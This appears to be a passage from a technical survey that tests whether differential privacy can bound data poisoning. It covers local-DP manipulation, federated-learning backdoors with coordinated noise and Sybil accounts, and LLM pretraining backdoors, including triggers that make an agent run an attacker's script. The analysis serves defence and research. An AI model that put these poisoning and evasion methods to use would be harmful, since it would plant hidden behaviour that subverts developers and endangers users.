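The 2026 paper also identifies the mistake behind the certificates of Liu and colleagues, whose group privacy formula looked doubtful in the discussion of certified predictions above. When R records change, a batch is more likely to contain at least one of them, and it may contain several, each of which can shift the sum of the gradients by the full clipping length. DP-SGD has to hide both effects. The earlier proof accounted for the higher probability but assumed that all the changed records together could shift the sum no further than one can.

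The proof is therefore invalid, but the size of the error in a given certificate depends on how many changed images each batch contains. In the 2026 paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, each image enters a batch with probability 128/50,000. If 80 images have changed, a batch contains at least one of them 18.5% of the time and 0.205 of them on average, so counting several as one understates their average effect by only about a tenth. If 1,000 images have changed, a batch contains at least one of them 92% of the time and 2.56 on average, so the same mistake understates the effect by almost two thirds. The claim that 52% of predictions were safe against 80 changes is now unproven, but a correct calculation might lower that percentage only slightly if the batches were small.

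The paper's simple repair for the old formula is to divide the noise by R. This is safe but very pessimistic, because it assumes that whenever one changed record enters a batch, all the others do too. The privacy profile instead uses the actual probability of each possible number of changed records in a batch.

### The size of the trigger and the number of models

The experiments in the 2026 paper use only MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small changes to the input. One MNIST test allows the attacker a change of length 0.2 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A typical backdoor trigger, such as a white three-by-three-pixel square on a black background, has a length of 3. That is 15 times the standard deviation, so no realistic vote would be enough for a certificate against it. Matching the noise to the trigger would require a standard deviation of 3 in every pixel, three times the range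 from black to white, which would hide the digit.

These certificates therefore cover faint triggers spread over an image but not the easily visible patches used in most of the backdoor tests described earlier. The combination formula works with any kind of randomness at prediction time that has a known privacy profile. A developer worried about patches could look for a kind that protects against changes to a limited number of pixels instead of changes of a limited length, but the paper does not test this.

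DP-SGD certificates also require many training runs. For large amounts of noise, the paper finds that each step behaves almost like adding ordinary Gaussian noise. R changed records then have about the same effect as moving an input by

R · γ · √T / σ

standard deviations, where γ is the probability that a record enters a batch and T is the number of steps. The CIFAR-10 experiments use σ = 3 and eight passes over the data, or about 3,125 steps, which gives 0.048 for each changed record. Ten changed records have an effect of 0.48, and with two labels and an unchanged input, the leading label needs more than 68% of the votes.

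The developer can only estimate that share by training models. If 100 models all choose the same label, a standard calculation gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 93.3%, which is enough for a certificate against 31 changed records. If 1,000 models all agree, the lower limit rises to 99.3% and the certificate covers 51 records.

Partitioning takes much less computation. Each of the 100 models trains on a hundredth of the data, so training all of them takes about as much computation as training one model on the full dataset for the same number of passes. But with either method, the certificate applies only to the combined vote, as it does in Liu and colleagues' method.

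## Participants who send false data: local privacy and federated learning

In the poisoning attacks described so far, the developer collected the records and added the noise, so the attacker could not interfere with the noise. Some companies avoid collecting raw data by using local differential privacy (local DP), in which each person's device adds noise to its answer before sending it. The privacy guarantee then holds even if the company is dishonest or a thief breaks into its servers. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) mention in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* that Google used local DP to collect Chrome users' default homepages, Microsoft used it to collect Windows 10 usage statistics, and Apple used it to identify popular emojis.

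Earlier sections covered central DP, where a trusted collector adds the noise. In local DP, each participant's device adds it. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that local DP requires little trust but provably limits how useful the results can be. It also has a security problem, because a dishonest participant controls the device that is supposed to add the noise.

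### A survey with random answers

The simplest form of local DP is randomised response. Suppose a health service asks a million people whether they have a certain illness. Each person's phone sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). The first probability is e^ε times the second, so a single report satisfies DP. At ε = 0.1, the phone sends the true answer only 52.5% of the time.

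The health service has to correct for the false answers. If a share f of the people are ill, the expected share of "yes" reports is q + f(p − q). Solving for f gives

estimate = (share of "yes" reports − q)/(p − q).

At ε = 0.1, about 47.5% of the reports would be "yes" if nobody were ill, and about 48.5% if 20% of people were ill. The service therefore subtracts 47.5% and multiplies the remainder by 20.

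This multiplication increases the effect of false reports. In the corrected estimate, each "yes" report counts as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) ill people, which is 10.5 at ε = 0.1, and each "no" counts as −9.5. On average, an honest participant counts as 1 if ill and 0 if healthy. A healthy person who skips the random step and always sends "yes" counts as 10.5 ill people. If 1% of the participants do this, the estimate rises by 10.5 percentage points, for example from 20% to 30.5%. The table compares this with the typical error from the noise when a million people answer honestly.

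| ε | Chance that a phone sends the true answer | Ill people that one liar counts as | Rise in the estimate if 1% lie | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | 10.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.58 | 1.6 points | 0.10 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.16 | 1.2 points | 0.04 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.02 | 1.0 point | 0.01 points |

Stronger privacy helps this attacker, even though Ma and colleagues proved that it limits poisoning. Their theorem applies only if the attacker changes the data and leaves the algorithm alone. If the liars typed "yes" and let their phones randomise the answer, they would raise the estimate by only 1 point at any ε. Instead, they skip the random step, which changes the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply. With central DP, the same liars could also raise the estimate by only 1 point, and at ε = 0.1 the noise would change a count of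 a million people by about ten.

### Why a better protocol does not help

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that randomised response shares this weakness with every local protocol in which each person sends one message and the collector asks no follow-up questions. For yes-or-no data, one can produce any such private message by applying randomised response and then processing the result, so an attack on randomised response works against all of these protocols.

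The collector cannot reliably detect the attack either. Suppose half of the participants are ill and the attacker controls a random 1% of the phones. At ε = 0.1, about 50.5% of the reports will be "yes", the same share as in an honest population where 60% are ill. Robust statistics, which tries to limit the effect of bad data, cannot solve this because the reports contain too little information to tell the two cases apart.

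If m of the n participants lie, the error of the best possible protocol is roughly proportional to

1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term comes from the noise and the second from participants who send false data. With a million participants, the false data does more damage than the noise once more than about 1,000 of them send it.

Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If a company wants to know how often people type each of d words, m liars among n participants can distort the estimated distribution by about m√d/(εn). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, roughly 1% of participants could make the estimates useless for a dictionary of 10,000 words with ε = 1.

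The error that liars can cause still depends on the protocol. In one popular design, each person sends a noisy yes-or-no answer for every word in a dictionary of d words. Liars can then cause about √d times as much error as they could with the best protocols, or 100 times as much for 10,000 words. The best protocols limit each person's influence by compressing the report to a single bit. They are about as accurate as other protocols when everyone is honest.

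### Promoting an item with fake accounts

Cao and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to make particular items look popular, such as a phishing page in a list of common homepages. The attacker creates fake accounts, and each sends the report that most increases the estimates for these target items. In the protocol where each user sends one noisy answer per item, a fake account can answer "yes" for every target item. It can also answer "yes" for some random items, so that its total number of "yes" answers looks normal.

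For this protocol, Cao and colleagues derive a formula for the total increase in the targets' estimated shares:

gain = β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1).

Here β is the share of accounts that are fake, r is the number of targets, and f is the targets' true combined share. If 5% of accounts are fake and promote one item with a true share of 1%, its estimated share rises by 16 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 105 points at ε = 0.1. An estimate can exceed 100% because the correction does not cap it. Cao and colleagues proved for three common protocols that a smaller ε gives the attacker a larger gain.

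The attack also works when a company only wants a list of the most popular items. With 5% fake accounts, the attacker put ten randomly chosen, less popular items into the top 15. Fake accounts are cheap; earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that a phone-verified Google account cost between 3 and 50 cents. For a service with a million real users, reaching 5% would take about 52,600 fake accounts, which would have cost between $1,600 and $26,000.

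*Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on estimates of averages and variances that work better when ε is large, meaning that privacy is weaker. A company therefore cannot make local DP safe against false reports just by weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Defences for local DP and how attackers get around them

Cao and colleagues tested two main defences. Normalisation adjusts the estimated shares so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. Fake-user detection looks for groups of answers that occur together too often. The noise in honest users' reports will rarely produce "yes" for the same ten items in thousands of reports, so the collector can discard accounts that fit this pattern.

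The table shows how much ten target cities gained in a test with census data on 389,894 people in 102 cities, with 5% fake accounts and ε = 1. In the first protocol, each person reports either their true city or another chosen at random. In the third, a hash function sorts the cities into a few groups, and each person reports a noisy group number.

| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Detection | Both |
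|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy item | 272 points | 43 points | – | – |
| One noisy answer per item | 158 points | 46 points | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy hash | 118 points | 43 points | 118 points | 43 points |

Detection worked perfectly for the second protocol, but only because all the fake accounts promoted the same ten cities. When each account promoted a random selection of the ten, the attacker gained somewhat less but escaped detection. Detection also failed when there were only one or two target cities, or when at most 0.1% of accounts were fake. Detection is hard to use with the first protocol because a fake report names one city, just as an honest report does.

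Later defences include LDPGuard and LDPRecover, both cited in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025). *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) studies attackers who want to change the order of items. Normalisation does not stop them because it preserves the order, and fake-user detection performed poorly. The paper instead uses LDPRecover, which tries to reconstruct accurate shares from poisoned reports. Any such method needs some assumption about the attack or the honest data, because Cheu and colleagues proved that the reports alone may not be enough.

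### Federated learning

Federated learning lets a keyboard app learn to predict the next word without its developer seeing what people type. Google introduced it for this purpose in 2017, as McMahan and Thakurta (2022) explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, and has used it for word prediction and emoji suggestions in its keyboard, Gboard. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, also mention systems at Apple and Meta.

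In each round of federated learning, a server sends the shared model to a selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which lists how much each parameter changed. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

An attacker who controls a device can send any update, not just one computed from poisoned data. In a model replacement attack, the attacker multiplies a malicious update by a large number so that it outweighs the honest ones. For example, if 20 devices take part and one multiplies its malicious update by 20, the average will contain that update at full strength.

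User-level DP protects everything one user contributes. The server can enforce it in much the same way as DP-SGD, by clipping each user's whole update instead of each example's gradient and then adding Gaussian noise to the sum.

If the server clips the updates, multiplying a malicious update no longer helps the attacker. Xie and colleagues tested multipliers of 1, 50 and 100 on models with user-level DP, and the attacks' success hardly changed. The privacy guarantee also holds when some users are malicious, because they don't control the server's noise.

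Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction, so several attackers can still push the model the same way. Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence called weak DP, which *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to suppress backdoors without much loss of performance. Xie and colleagues report that Naseri and colleagues (2022) found that both user-level DP and DP for individual examples offered protection. These results come from tests of particular attacks, so stronger attacks might still succeed.

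Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a backdoor that uses inputs unlikely to appear in ordinary training data. Few honest users have such inputs, so honest users' updates will probably do little to correct the model's behaviour on them. The attacker can then succeed with smaller updates, which clipping affects less.

### How many malicious users a certificate covers

With user-level DP, the certificates described earlier for poisoned records also work for malicious users, whatever updates they send. Xie and colleagues use a version of the earlier formula that allows for δ. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the leading label over many training runs, and F₂ the average confidence in the runner-up. The prediction is safe as long as the number of malicious users is below

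K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

In one experiment, 200 users trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 20 users in each round. With ε at about 0.63, the model was 97% accurate, and its most secure predictions were certified against about four malicious users, or 2% of all users.

δ was 0.0029, which is large because there were only 200 users. Even if the models were completely confident, so that F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0, the formula would give K = 4.5. A service with millions of users could choose a much smaller δ, which would remove this limit.

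The unit of privacy greatly affects how much poisoning DP can certify against. At ε of about 0.4, user-level DP certified some predictions against about five malicious users, who could have held roughly 1,250 poisoned images between them, according to Xie and colleagues. When the guarantee covered single images instead, the largest certificate was for about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is approximate because the image-level experiment had only ten users. That experiment also assumed that malicious users would follow the private training procedure on their own devices and change only their data. Certificates were smaller when users had very different kinds of data, because this made the shared model less accurate.

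Training many models on the same data increases the total privacy loss, as it does with Liu and colleagues' certificates. For a model that distinguished aeroplanes from birds, a certificate against four users at 80% confidence raised the total ε to 10.15. For higher confidence, the developer would have to train more models or accept a smaller certificate.

### When each device adds its own noise

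The server in these experiments sees every user's update before adding noise. Users who do not trust the server can run DP-SGD on their own devices instead, but a malicious user can then skip the noise, as in randomised response. Li and colleagues studied this setting with 120 users. Each round included 30 of them, six of whom were malicious. The server used one of six defences that look for and discard unusual updates.

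The researchers first tried two simple strategies, in which attackers either added the required noise or skipped it. Adding the noise weakened the attackers' backdoor but made their updates hard to distinguish from honest ones. The backdoor was much stronger without the noise, but several of the defences detected the updates. Across four image and text datasets, the attacks' average success rate against the six defences was 57.5% with noise and 51.9% without it.

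The attackers did better when they coordinated their noise. Each update looked noisy by itself, but the noise cancelled when the server added the updates, leaving the backdoor at nearly full strength. The average success rate rose to 90.3%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same as under the simpler attacks.

The attackers needed the noise in honest users' updates to hide their own. In a test with handwritten digits, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against three of the defences at ε = 5. At ε = 10, where honest updates contained less noise, the same defences reduced its success to between 11% and 14%. Another test varied the number of attackers. One defence cut the success rate to 4% when two of the 30 users were malicious, but with four the attack succeeded 93% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested countermeasures designed against the new attack,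 and all of them made the model less useful or weakened its privacy.

A single malicious device may be enough for an attack, even if it participates only occasionally. *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates of 70% to 100% for such a device in most scenarios. The paper studies federated learning in general, so its results do not show how well the attack would work against a server that enforces user-level DP with a small ε.

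A trusted server could look for suspicious updates before adding noise, so that the noise would not hide them. But one user's update could change which other updates a filter on raw updates discards, so the developer would need a new privacy proof that includes the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues' attack on deduplication invalidated the usual proof for the same reason. Xie and colleagues argue that such a defence would leave their certificates valid because later processing cannot weaken DP, but that is true only if the defence works on results that are already private.

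### One attacker with many accounts

A user-level guarantee applies to each account, because the server cannot see who controls it. If the guarantee is ε = 0.1 for one account, an attacker who controls 50 accounts (a Sybil attack) is limited only by the group guarantee of ε = 5.

An earlier example, with ε = 0.1 and average confidences of 90% and 5%, gave a certificate against 14 poisoned records. If each record stands for a user, an attacker needs 15 accounts to exceed that limit, which would cost at most $7.50 at the prices above. The attack might still fail, but the certificate would no longer rule it out. A developer who relies on such a guarantee therefore has to make accounts hard to obtain, for example by checking identities or limiting how many new accounts can take part in training.

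### Moving the noise to hardware that outsiders can check

To avoid the weakness of local DP, Cheu and colleagues recommend that companies either verify that each device runs the correct software or use cryptography to get the accuracy of central DP without a trusted collector. But cryptography does not stop Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates fake accounts. *Confidential Federated Computations* lists these attacks among the weaknesses of systems that combine users' updates cryptographically, and proposes secure server hardware instead. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines such hardware with a new cryptographic protocol for collecting statistics from devices.

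In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed verifying DP on servers as a major challenge for federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system that Google has since deployed to address it. Phones encrypt their data and attach a policy that limits which programs may process it. These programs can use the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server. Outsiders can inspect a public log of the permitted programs. Gboard models trained this way are more accurate than those from the previous system and have smaller privacy budgets.

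This design should also restrict attackers, although the paper's abstract presents it as an advance in privacy and does not mention poisoning. The server adds the noise, so a malicious phone cannot skip it. If the server also does the training, the phone can no longer send an arbitrary update and can influence the model only through the data it uploads. But the hardware cannot verify that a person typed the uploaded text, or detect that a thousand accounts belong to the same attacker.

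## Checking a guarantee against an attack with 250 poisoned documents

A guarantee against k poisoned records is useful only if an attacker needs more than k of them. Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models would require more poison. But in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried.

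The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The attacker wanted the models to behave normally except when they encountered a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, after which they should write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They ran each setup three times and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data, which made 72 models in total.

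To test whether the attack worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work on any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

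Larger models were no harder to poison. According to Anthropic, the smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents and had the smallest rise in perplexity, about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes had nearly the same results. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

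They found the same pattern with other behaviours. When they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

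The main experiment used a fairly harmless behaviour and tested the models before any further training. In the German experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

### How many documents other attacks need

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could cause a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it when the trigger appears. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training.

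The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, the figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

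That 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, so this attack required far more poisoned text than the one with gibberish. When Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That rate may be enough for an attacker with many potential victims, but it is weak evidence that a few thousand documents reliably produce this behaviour.

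The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may stay nearly constant as clean data grow, but it also differs greatly from one behaviour to another, as attacks on fine-tuning show. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool chosen by the attacker. In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attack on a model's training to refuse harmful requests succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 90 poisoned examples.

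Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training with DPO deactivated the backdoor, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment, DPO left the path trigger's success rate at about 91%. One likely reason for the difference is that the preference data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with running a command.

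An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that posting on public discussion pages is a feasible way to do this, and stresses the need to estimate how much of the posted text survives web crawling and the developer's filters. The 250 documents are those that reach the model, so an attacker may have to post many more.

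### A check in seven steps

Suppose an attacker tries the gibberish attack on a model with VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A developer can check whether the guarantee helps as follows.

1. State the attacker's goal as an event that has a probability. Here, training produces a model that writes gibberish when a given prompt contains the trigger.
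2. List what the attacker can add, change or remove. This attacker can add 250 documents but cannot alter other people's pages or choose the order of training.
3. Convert those changes into units of privacy, using the definition of neighbouring datasets behind the published ε. If that definition covers only adding or removing a record, replacing one counts as two changes.
4. Ask whether the attacker also changes inputs to the finished model. Here, someone has to put the trigger in a prompt.
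5. Find out who adds the noise. The developer's servers do so here, so the attacker cannot skip it, as a dishonest participant in local DP can.
6. Choose the baseline. The group privacy formula compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data.
7. Calculate the bound for the number of units from step 3.

Step 4 affects the baseline in step 6. The group privacy formula holds for a prompt that contains the trigger if both probabilities are for that prompt. A developer who has tested the clean model only on ordinary prompts does not know the right starting probability. A joint certificate, such as those in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, avoids this problem for small changes to an input.

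To decide whether DP is a good defence, the developer also has to compare the private model with an ordinary one trained on the same poisoned data, as Oprea and Jagielski did.

### Converting documents into sequences

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about twice the length expected from the recipe, probably because the models' tokenizer splits random text into more pieces than the tokenizer used to generate it. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410.2 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the attack changes at least 411 units.

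That minimum assumes that the poisoned documents are packed with no gaps. If they are scattered through a long stream of text that the developer cuts into 1,024-token sequences, each document overlaps 2.64 sequences on average, and all 250 overlap about 660. A partly poisoned sequence still counts as a changed record.

Adding a document to such a stream can also move every later cut, which changes sequences the attacker didn't write. VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover this effect, so the calculations below assume the other sequences stay the same.

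Counting documents can be misleading when their lengths differ. Hu and colleagues' smallest attack used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack, but they contained only about 500,000 tokens. Those documents would fill 489 sequences if packed together, not many more than the gibberish attack's 411, but would appear in about 3,000 if scattered through the training data.

The choice of unit matters just as much for privacy. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) discusses a dataset of about 166,000 births in 2014 that Israel's Ministry of Health released with ε = 9.98. If the unit is one birth, a mother who gave birth twice that year has a weaker guarantee of ε = 19.96.

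### What ε = 2 rules out

Suppose private training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that writes gibberish after the trigger. The group privacy formula limits this chance to 0.74% with one poisoned sequence, 5.5% with two, and 40% with three. With four, the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer constrains the attacker.

The true starting probability is probably much lower, since nothing in a clean model's training links this trigger to gibberish. But even if it were one in a billion, the limit would pass 100% at 11 sequences. For 411 sequences, the factor is e^822, or about 10^357.

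The developer can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate ε from it. To keep the probability from rising more than tenfold, kε can be at most ln(10), or about 2.3. The table shows the largest ε that meets this limit, ignoring δ.

| Unit of privacy | Units changed by the attack | Largest ε for a tenfold limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, poisoned text packed together | 411 | 0.0056 |
| Sequence, poisoned text scattered | about 660 | 0.0035 |
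| Document | 250 | 0.0092 |
| Contributor, if one account posts everything | 1 | 2.3 |

Making each document the unit of privacy would help only a little. Protection at the level of the contributor would help a great deal if the attacker had only one account, because VaultGemma's ε of 2 would then be small enough. If the attacker had 250 accounts, ε would again have to be as low as 0.0092.

The attack in *SilentCall* used 750 poisoned examples, which made up at least 19% of the fine-tuning data. To limit the rise to tenfold, the developer would need an ε of about 0.003. Enough noise to hide that much of the data would also hide most of what the developer wants the model to learn.

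### A tighter calculation for Gaussian noise

The group privacy formula is pessimistic because it applies the worst possible ratio once for every changed record. With Gaussian noise, k records can shift a result at most k times as far as one record can, and this gives a tighter limit. Let μ be the largest shift that one record can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If an event has probability p on clean data, its probability after k records change is at most

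Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A single release with Gaussian noise and VaultGemma's ε and δ has a μ of about 0.33. The table compares the two limits for an event with a starting probability of 0.1%.

| Sequences changed | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit for one Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% | 0.29% |
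| 2 | 5.5% | 0.76% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 4 | no limit | 3.9% |
| 10 | no limit | 59% |
| 20 | no limit | 99.98% |

The Gaussian calculation extends the useful range from three sequences to perhaps ten, still far short of 411. To keep the rise below tenfold for 411 sequences, μ would need to be about 0.0019. At VaultGemma's δ, this corresponds to an ε of about 0.0093, compared with 0.0056 from the simpler formula.

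VaultGemma's training, however, added noise over 100,000 steps rather than in a single release, and each sequence had only about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch. The approximation used earlier for DP-SGD certificates, R · γ · √T / σ, accounts for this. With VaultGemma's noise setting of 0.61, 411 sequences could shift the result by about 8.7 standard deviations, enough to make an event with a probability of 0.1% practically certain. The approximation is meant for larger noise settings and understates the shift here, so the true limit is no tighter.

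More careful accounting cannot fix this, because the training settings cause the problem. In the worst case, all the poisoned gradients point in the same direction. Anyone who saw the noisy sums from every step could then add them up and clearly detect the shift. A proof that assumed outsiders see only the finished model might give a better limit, but the standard analysis of DP-SGD does not make that assumption.

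To limit the rise to tenfold, the developer would need about 11 times as much noise, which means raising the setting from 0.61 to roughly 7. Larger batches would not make up for the extra noise, because poisoned sequences would enter more of them. The developer could instead use 11 times as many sequences with the same noise, batch size and number of steps, so that each sequence entered fewer batches. That would take almost 150 trillion tokens.

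Souly and colleagues' result is therefore less discouraging for DP than for defenders who rely on clean text to dilute the poison. If an attacker always needs about 250 documents, DP can more easily hide their combined influence in a larger training set. If the attacker instead needed a fixed percentage of the training set, 11 times as much data would mean 11 times as many poisoned documents, and the bound would not improve.

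### Tests of private language models

An attack may fail even when the bound rules nothing out. The most direct evidence comes from Waheed and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, in which DP-SGD nearly stopped a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned reviews but only halved the success of one planted with 673.

They suggest that 67 poisoned reviews are a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, while thousands of them form a group whose gradients point the same way. The 411 sequences in the gibberish attack fall between 67 and 673, but we can't infer from this how well the attack would work. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and training a whole model on billions of web sequences may be quite different.

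No one seems to have published a test of the 250-document attack on a language model pretrained with DP. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, a private GPT-2 failed to learn often-repeated facts, so a private model might not learn the trigger from 250 documents. But Diwan and colleagues found that VaultGemma can complete some passages that appear repeatedly on the web, so a private model might still learn a trigger that is repeated often enough.

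If the developer uses DP, the number of poisoned documents needed might also depend on the amount of training data. Souly and colleagues' models could learn from large, unusual gradients, which random text probably produces early in training. DP-SGD clips those gradients and adds noise that does not depend on how quickly the model learns. Repeating the attack on private and ordinary models of several sizes, while varying the number of poisoned documents widely, would test this.

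### What a privacy audit measures

Developers sometimes test a privacy guarantee with an audit, which attacks the training method and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. In a simple audit, the auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it. An attack then tries to tell the two groups apart. If it flags a fraction T of the models trained with the record and a fraction F of the others, the earlier bound on membership inference gives

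ε ≥ ln((T − δ)/F).

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind, and the attack flags 200 of those trained with the record and 30 of the others. The ratio of these fractions gives an ε of about 1.9. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.4. This disproves a claim of ε = 1 but not a claim of ε = 2.

An audit can therefore disprove a claimed value but cannot confirm it. A better attack might have flagged more models and disproved ε = 2 as well. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes an attacker who tampers with a pretrained model before a developer fine-tunes it with DP-SGD, so that one internal unit becomes active only if a particular record is in the fine-tuning data. This attack reveals nearly as much as the theory allows, although the theory assumes an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. An auditor who used an untampered model could get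 a much lower value of ε for the same training method.

Passing an audit is even weaker evidence of resistance to poisoning. The usual audit changes one record, while the gibberish attack changes at least 411. Even if an audit could prove that ε was exactly 2 for one sequence, the calculations above would still give no useful limit for 411. An audit also measures whether anyone can detect a record's influence on the model, not whether that influence makes the model write gibberish.

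An auditor could insert all 411 poisoned sequences and count how often the backdoor works. The developer would learn more about poisoning from this direct test of one attack than from a standard audit, but the test would not rule out a stronger attack with better-designed documents.

### Guidelines, a taxonomy and a different kind of bound

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* help mainly with steps 3 and 5 of the check. Near and colleagues describe common units of privacy, explain whom people have to trust in central and local DP, and list privacy hazards, such as mistakes in the software that adds the noise. The guidelines are for evaluating privacy, so a developer worried about poisoning has to add the attacker's goal and the number of units the attacker can change. When NIST released a draft in 2023, it quoted its privacy specialist Naomi Lefkovitz describing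 DP as a layer of defence that "won't prevent all types of attacks".

The work of Cummings and colleagues is more useful for steps 1, 2 and 6. They describe every privacy attack using three roles. The crafter determines the source of the dataset, the unit of privacy and the target. The attacker has a goal, some access to the results and some knowledge of the population and the dataset. The evaluator chooses a measure of success and a baseline, which is usually how well someone with the attacker's knowledge would do without seeing the release.

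They applied this to the Israeli birth data and considered three attackers: a health organisation that already holds many of the records, a chain of baby shops that knows some facts about its customers, and a curious individual. The designers of the release had capped ε at 10 partly because earlier releases had used similar values. Cummings and colleagues argue that running the listed attacks, or analysing them mathematically, would have given the ministry a clearer idea of the risk. They cite a theorem that limits an attacker's probability of reconstructing a record to e^ε times the baseline. At ε = 9.98 that factor is about 21,600, so even for a baseline of one in 1,000 the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

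The taxonomy covers attackers who want to learn something, so for poisoning, a developer would have to add the goal of changing the model's behaviour. It also distinguishes between datasets that someone constructs and datasets drawn at random from a population, but a poisoned dataset is a mixture of the two. The attacker constructs 411 sequences, and the other 12.7 billion come from the web.

*Abstract Gradient Training* offers another way to carry out step 7. It calculates a range that must contain every model the attacker could produce, rather than a limit on how much the probability of an outcome can change. Suppose a developer trains one parameter in batches of 100, clips each gradient to between −1 and 1, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker who replaces five examples in the first batch can change the average gradient by at most 0.1, and therefore the parameter by at most 0.01.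 The calculation for the next training step must allow for every value in that range and for new poisoned examples, so the range usually widens. If all the models in the final range give the same answer to an input, the developer can certify that answer.

The method can cover attackers who make small changes to many examples as well as those who replace a few examples entirely. It applies to one model and dataset, and doesn't require noise or a vote among many models. It may fail to certify some secure predictions, but any it does certify are secure. The simplest version tracks an upper and a lower limit for each parameter, and the paper also uses more precise optimisation methods to narrow these ranges. For a model with a billion parameters and 100,000 training steps, the ranges would probably become too wide to certify anything.

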